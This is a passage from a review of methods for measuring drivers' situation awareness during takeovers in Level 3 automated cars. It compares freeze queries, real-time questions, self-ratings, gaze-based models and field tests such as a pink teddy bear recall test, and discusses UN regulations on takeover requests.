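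People woken from deeper sleep also showed contradictory signs of alertness. In the first 30 seconds after they took over, slow brain waves typical of sleep were still stronger than in drivers who had been awake, but their heart rate was nearly ten beats a minute higher. Neither difference was significant in the next 30 seconds. Tomzig and colleagues attribute the faster heart rate to the stress of having to act at once. They recommend not waking people from deeper sleep to take over or, if that is unavoidable, giving them time to recover first. Aviation guidelines tell pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

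The takeover was easy, on a straight road with no other traffic. On a busy motorway, a newly woken driver would also have to notice a car on the left and judge its speed. Nobody asked these participants what was around them, so the experiment does not show how quickly awareness returns after sleep. SAGAT could test that, but drivers would keep waking up during a freeze of several minutes and would be groggier for the early queries than for the later ones, so the experimenter would have to keep the freeze short.

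### What the rules give the driver

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It covers automated lane keeping and uses the term "transition demand" for a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin to stop no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. While stopping, it normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared and switches on its hazard lights.

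At 120 km/h, the car covers 333 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres. If the driver does nothing, the car therefore stops about 18 seconds and 470 metres after the request. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the permitted stretch, it has to issue the request early enough for the car to stop in time. It issues a request for an unexpected event as soon as it detects one.

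Ten seconds is slightly more than the review's average of 8.65 seconds. Most people can take the wheel in that time, but drivers in Gothenburg needed 15 seconds before they looked at the road normally, and Tomzig and colleagues' participants took more than ten seconds on average to respond.

The automatic stop makes this shortfall less dangerous. A driver who has not understood the scene after ten seconds does not have to act, because the car can slow down by itself. In many experiments, by contrast, the car would hit an obstacle if the driver did nothing, so drivers had to act whether or not they were ready.

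But the stop gives more protection to a driver who fails to respond than to one who responds too soon. If the driver in the motorway scene turns the wheel firmly after two seconds, they give up the remaining eight seconds of automated driving and may pull out in front of the car on the left. A car that stops in a motorway lane is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

UNECE requires on-board displays to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the car issues a takeover demand, to help drivers return their attention to the road sooner. This requirement doesn't apply to a book or phone in the driver's hand.

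In June 2026, the UN adopted a broader set of rules, its first global ones for automated driving, which are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a new UN regulation, No. 185, and a parallel global technical regulation. The United Nations (2026) sent No. 185 to its member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. China is drafting more detailed mandatory standards for Level 3 and 4 cars, with stronger requirements for user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

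The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass or fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers will therefore probably have to justify the warning they give, and evidence about awareness could matter more than it does under a ten-second rule. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, the global technical regulation requires the car to check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself into a "mitigated risk condition".

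The UN regulation refers to whether the driver is looking at the area relevant to driving and touching the steering wheel. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have since proposed stricter conditions, under which the car would not hand over to a driver who was not suitably engaged and would go straight to the mitigated risk condition if there was too little time for a handover. Such a rule would probably stop a driver from taking control while still looking at a phone, but it would not stop one who was looking straight ahead and had missed the car on the left.

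## Can another measure do the job better?

A SAGAT freeze can show that a driver who looked straight ahead missed the car on the left, but it needs a simulator and interrupts the drive. Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021), in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, mention a team that decided against SAGAT for a takeover study because it feared the interruptions could counteract the out-of-the-loop state it wanted to examine.

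SAGAT is still much more common than the alternatives. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) reports that a Google Scholar search in August 2018 found 1,850 papers that mention SAGAT, compared with 708 for the self-rating questionnaire SART and 367 for SPAM. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues want researchers to move to another measure, and some of their objections are familiar: people may forget things during a freeze, behave differently after it, and know things they cannot report. They also cite a 2004 experiment in which freezes made people worse at a hazard perception test, which is hard to reconcile with Endsley's count of 11 studies that found no harm from freezes.

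Another objection to SAGAT is that blanking the screen takes away information people normally leave on their displays instead of memorising. In a 2009 planning experiment, teams communicated by voice, video or data link, and their SAGAT scores fell as the link got richer, because they had less to remember. An experimenter who relied on the scores would have given the teams voice only. Similarly, a car display that shows the surrounding traffic could lower a driver's score while helping them drive.

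### Asking while the drive continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Frank Durso and colleagues used with air traffic controllers in the 1990s, leaves the displays on. The experimenter asks a question, usually aloud, about the past, present or future of the situation while the operator keeps working. *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (2024) explains that SPAM records response time as well as accuracy, because response time shows how easily the person can access the information. Someone who remembers the answer gives it at once, someone who knows where to look takes a moment, and someone with no idea has to search. SPAM can therefore detect that a person knows where to find a fact they don't remember, which SAGAT's freeze can't.

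Asking questions while the driver is driving works badly in a takeover. Suppose the experimenter asks the driver in the motorway scene, two seconds after the request, whether anything is coming up on the left. A driver who had not thought of the mirror now looks at it and answers correctly. The delay suggests that they didn't know before, but the question has made them look and may have prevented a collision. The delay could also mean that the driver was busy steering. To account for this, the experimenter can first signal that a question is waiting, then time how long the driver takes to accept it separately from how long they take to answer. But a driver with four seconds left would probably let the question wait.

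Endsley's meta-analysis found SPAM less sensitive and more intrusive than SAGAT. SPAM is better suited to Level 2 driving, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road already. In a Level 3 car, a question about the traffic would draw a driver's attention away from a book before the takeover request came.

Martelaro, Sirkin and Ju's *DAZE* (2015) presented a version for cars, modelled on the traffic reports in navigation apps such as Waze. For example, shortly after the car passes an accident, a screen reports it and asks whether the driver noticed any emergency vehicles. The driver can also mark on a map where things were. *Toward Measurement of Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), by Daze's developers, argues that the leading techniques are ill-suited to automated driving, especially on real roads, and describes trials of Daze in a simulator and on the road.

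Daze is safe to use while the car drives itself, and its questions resemble ones that drivers already get from their phones. But the alert reveals part of the answer, since a driver who hears of an accident can guess that there was an ambulance. Some alerts would also have to report events that never happened. Drivers have to look at a screen to answer, and the questions concern things the car has already passed. After a takeover, a question about the car on the left could come only after the driver had found out that it was there. The trials tested whether Daze could capture drivers' awareness of their surroundings and how practical it was, but not whether its scores predict takeovers.

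### Rating one's own awareness

SART avoids interruptions by waiting until the drive is over. Drivers then rate how much the situation demanded of them, how much attention they had to give it, and how well they understood it. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

A SART score is a driver's rating of their understanding, minus the demand on their attention, plus the supply of attention they have. Suppose a driver rates each from 1 to 7. Near a closed lane, they rate understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 4, for a score of 3. On an empty road, they change only the demand rating, to 2, and the score rises to 7 although they don't claim to understand any more. SART therefore measures workload as well as awareness.

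Like other self-ratings, SART cannot reflect a car that the driver never saw. Drivers also fill in the questionnaire knowing how the takeover ended, so they may rate their understanding lower if that car then sounded its horn. De Zwart and colleagues, citing an earlier review by Endsley, report that self-ratings follow people's confidence in what they know and do not correlate with objective measures of awareness.

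Knowing how the takeover ended may also explain part of the link between SART scores and successful takeovers in Hueting's experiment.

SART can show whether drivers feel informed. Zhou, Yang and de Winter describe a study in which spoken information about the surroundings raised drivers' SART scores, their trust in the car and their performance on a non-driving task. A designer with only those ratings could not tell whether the drivers knew more or were merely more comfortable. Comfort without knowledge would be dangerous, because a driver who wrongly feels informed sees less reason to check the mirror.

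### Questions after the drive, and a test worth copying

A questionnaire given after the drive can also ask about particular parts of it. *Assessing Situation Awareness while Driving with Automation* tested one in four conditions, which ranged from Level 2 to Level 3 with the scenery blacked out. The questionnaire distinguished three levels of awareness for things that people could see on the road while the car drove. It distinguished only two for perception during the takeover request and for other aspects of awareness, which matched the drivers' reaction times.

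Psychologists call this a known-groups test. Researchers create groups that must differ and check whether the measure ranks them in the right order. A measure unrelated to awareness would put four conditions in the predicted order by chance once in 24 attempts. Freeze studies should copy this design, because most SAGAT studies of takeovers compare displays or warnings whose effect on awareness nobody knows beforehand.

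The blacked-out scenery is an easy case for a questionnaire, though, because people know they were looking at nothing and would say so on almost any form. Distinguishing a Level 2 driver from an ordinary Level 3 driver is harder and more informative.

The drop from three levels to two also has two possible explanations. Drivers may have caught up once the request made them look at the road, or they may have been unable to say afterwards what they had known at that moment because they had since seen the rest of the takeover. A freeze shortly after the request, in the same four conditions, would help to decide between the two explanations.

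### Scoring where people look

De Winter and colleagues propose measuring eye movements instead of asking questions. An eye tracker records continuously, without interrupting the drive or relying on the driver's memory. But gaze data need context, because many quick glances may show high awareness on a busy road and distraction on an empty one. So they compare each glance with what was happening at the time, much as SAGAT compares each answer with the simulator's record.

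In one study, 86 students watched six dials on a screen for seven 90-second periods. They had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a line, which happened about once a second. The gaze score was the share of crossings for which the student had looked at the right dial within half a second of the crossing. After each period the screen went blank, and the students drew from memory where the six pointers had been. A drawn pointer counted as right if it was on the correct side of the line.

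| | Gaze score | Freeze score |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Looks at the right dial at the right time | Pointers remembered on the correct side |
| Correlation with performance across students | .78 | .20 |

The difference is striking, but it is weaker evidence about driving than it seems. The students had to press the bar as each crossing happened, and they could hardly do that without looking at the dial. They pressed it for 61% of the crossings they had looked at and 28% of the others. The gaze score therefore comes close to measuring performance itself. De Winter and colleagues criticise performance-based measures of awareness as circular, but their own experiment has some of the same problem.

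The freeze score was unlikely to do well in this experiment. The pointers moved at random, so the students had nothing to understand and no experience to draw on, and they averaged 57.7% where guessing would give 50%. With 42 right-or-wrong answers per student, luck alone would spread the scores with a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Luck could therefore account for almost four-fifths of the variance between students, which leaves a reliability of roughly .21. A score that unreliable could not be expected to correlate above about .46 with any other measure, and the observed correlation of .20 would correspond to a true correlation of about .43. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task, such as running a power plant.

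Gaze measures can correlate with SAGAT scores. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Moore and Gugerty in which air traffic controllers who spent more of their time looking at important aircraft did better on both the task and SAGAT.

The main objection to using gaze is that drivers can look at something without understanding it. In Endsley's terms, a glance is part of situation assessment, not awareness itself. Petya Ventsislavova of Nottingham Trent University, one of the experts de Zwart and colleagues interviewed, said that a driver who sees something does not necessarily grasp whether it is a hazard. De Winter and colleagues concede that a sizeable share of collisions involve drivers who looked but failed to see, and that a driver's attention can be elsewhere while their eyes are on the right object.

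Gaze scoring also requires a person or program to decide what a driver ought to look at. In the interview with de Zwart and colleagues, de Winter suggested running a self-driving car's software in the background and lowering a driver's score for not checking the mirrors when the software predicts they should. He added that this would measure driving rather than awareness. Although he is one of SAGAT's main critics, he also said that it can still be seen as the way to measure awareness in its original sense.

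### Teaching a computer to read the eyes

Zhou, Yang and de Winter used a machine-learning program, LightGBM, to find which data mattered. Their data apparently came from the braking-car experiment in Lu's thesis, in which people rebuilt traffic scenes after watching clips of 1 to 20 seconds. LightGBM adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it to predict how well a person would rebuild the scene, on a scale from 0 to 1. With eye data alone, its predictions were off by about 0.10 on average and correlated at .72 with the actual scores.

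Some of that success may come from the length of the clips. The eye data included the number of times a person's gaze came to rest. At about three looks a second, a one-second clip allows around three and a 20-second clip around 60. People also rebuild a scene better after a longer clip, so the program could do quite well by working out the clip's length, without learning anything about what a person had noticed. Comparing it with a prediction from clip length alone would show how much the eye data add. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, Lu, Happee and de Winter suggest looks per second as a real-time measure, which would avoid this problem.

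A gaze model trained on people's answers also learns the faults in those answers. If people forget a car while they are rebuilding the scene, the model learns to predict answers that leave it out. This model's scores gave equal weight to errors in the number, distance and speed of the cars, so it has learned that weighting too. Nobody in the experiment said why a car was braking or whether the automation was still on, so the model cannot tell whether a driver knows these things. Training on many answers can average out lucky guesses, but it cannot make up for missing questions. Such a model may be very useful in a real car, where the traffic cannot be frozen to question the driver. It is not an independent check on SAGAT-like methods, because it is trained to predict the answers they collect.

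*Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* uses button presses as training data instead. People drove in virtual reality and pressed a button whenever they noticed a new road user. Four buttons indicated the direction of a vehicle, and four others indicated the direction of a pedestrian or cyclist. The presses record when awareness begins, which a freeze cannot do. The resulting model used the drivers' gaze to classify road users as noticed or not, and was correct for 79% of them.

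The presses also have faults. People told to report every road user will probably search harder than they normally would. When a press could have referred to several road users, the researchers used the driver's gaze to decide which one it was, so gaze helped determine some of the answers that the model then had to predict from gaze.

In the most recent of these studies, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking instead of questions about situation awareness. They recorded drivers' eyes in a Level 3 simulator during the five seconds before each takeover request, while the drivers watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages. They combined pupil size and the durations of eye movements and fixations into one score, and used it with other data to predict how quickly drivers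 would press the takeover button. Their best model correctly classified reaction time in 82% of test cases, and the eye score contributed more than any other factor.

This score probably does not measure awareness of the road. The drivers were busy with a screen during those five seconds, so their eye data mostly reflected the video or the news. Pupils also respond to screen brightness. The formula used to set the weights favours indicators that vary a lot and overlap little with the others, and it does not take into account what a driver knew. Wan and colleagues cautiously call the score a proxy for "SA-related visual-processing states".

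The prediction is uncertain as well. After exclusions, the study had 108 takeovers by 27 of its 42 participants, and a fifth of the takeovers served as the test set. An accuracy of 82% therefore means about 18 correct predictions out of 22, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 61% to 93%. Each driver contributed four takeovers. If a driver's takeovers were split between the training and test sets, the model may partly have learned to recognise quick and slow drivers.

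### A pink bear on the motorway

Researchers can't freeze traffic on a real motorway, so a team from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation, and the research company Westat used an object that an attentive driver could hardly miss. In *Teddy bears and driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021), a car with a huge pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket strapped to its back overtook each participant three times during a drive of about an hour. The bear stayed in view for about 30 seconds each time. After the drive, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen anything odd and, if they mentioned the bear, how many times they had seen it.

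*Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 31 drivers of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Twenty-three recalled the bear, but only seven of them also knew that it had appeared three times. Drivers who regularly used such systems and had the system on did best. Drivers without that experience did worst with the system on and fell in between with it off. Each group had only 10 or 11 people, so this order is not yet a firm result, but it is a reason for a larger study. It fits the earlier evidence that automation can raise or lower awareness.

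Eye recordings showed that, while the bear was in view, the eight drivers who later failed to recall it looked at the road straight ahead 77% of the time. The seven who got everything right did so 70% of the time, but looked towards the edges of the road and the sides more than twice as much as the first group. A system that rewards looking straight ahead would have wrongly ranked the first group higher. This is an illustration rather than proof, because the groups are small and a driver who failed to recall the bear may have noticed it and forgotten it within the hour.

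The test needs few questions and works in ordinary traffic, but it covers a single fact, mostly at level 1 of situation awareness, and works only once per person. It also doesn't transfer directly to Level 3 automation, because a driver who is reading with the manufacturer's permission will miss the bear without failing at anything. If a safety driver could intervene, an experimenter could instead have the bear car come up on the left just after a takeover request and ask about it once the driver had resumed control. That would amount to a SAGAT query without the freeze.

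### Thinking aloud

All the methods so far require someone to decide in advance what to ask about or look for. In a think-aloud study, drivers say what is on their minds and may mention things the experimenter had not considered. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, tried this in Dutch traffic jams with eight professional assessors, who train driving examiners. The participants sat in the back of a car behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road, while a hidden driver controlled the car. In sessions averaging 73 minutes, they received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times on their own initiative.

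The assessors kept talking about the traffic around them even while the system was on. One said that drivers need to know their "space cushion", the free room around the car, before taking over. Remarks like this show comprehension and planning that a query about the position of one car would not capture. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that safe use of a Level 3 system requires active monitoring, which makes Level 3 harder to distinguish from Level 2.

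The instructions may explain much of that result. The researchers told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system and take over whenever necessary, and asked them to talk about what they observed. People reading a book without such instructions might have had nothing to report. The assessors were also experts whose job is to notice traffic.

Speech has other limits as a measure. A driver who says nothing about the left lane may still know what is in it. Talking is slow and takes attention, and one theme in the transcripts was that taking over is an immediate reflex, which leaves little time for commentary. The themes can also depend on which model sorts the transcripts. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found four themes. They tried two other models as a check, and one found four themes and the other eight, with similar content. Think-aloud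 studies are therefore useful for choosing the queries in a later SAGAT study, but they are a poor way to score situation awareness.

### Choosing between them

None of these methods can replace a freeze for finding out whether a driver knows about the car on the left when they start to steer. SPAM comes closest, but its question makes the driver look in the mirror. On real roads, gaze is the most promising substitute because it can be recorded throughout the takeover. Researchers could first freeze a simulator at different moments to learn which glances go with correct answers, and then look for the same glances on the road. They would still need an independent test, such as a known-groups experiment, to show that the answers themselves can be trusted.

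| Measure | Levels covered | Usable on the road | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | 1 to 3, depending on the queries | No | Stops the drive |
| SPAM | 1 to 3, depending on the queries | Yes, but risky during a takeover | The question tells drivers where to look |
| Daze | Mainly 1 | Yes | Asks only after the event and draws the eyes to a screen |
| SART | No separate levels | Yes, after the drive | Drivers cannot rate what they missed |
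| Post-drive questionnaire | 1 to 3, depending on the questions | Yes | Memory and hindsight |
| Gaze scored against the scene | 1, with hints of 2 and 3 | Yes, if sensors also record the traffic | Drivers can look without noticing |
| Gaze model trained on answers | Those the answers covered | Yes, in principle | Inherits the faults of the answers |
| Pink bear recall | Mainly 1 | Yes | One fact, once per driver |
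| Thinking aloud | 1 to 3, if drivers mention them | Yes | Silence does not show ignorance |
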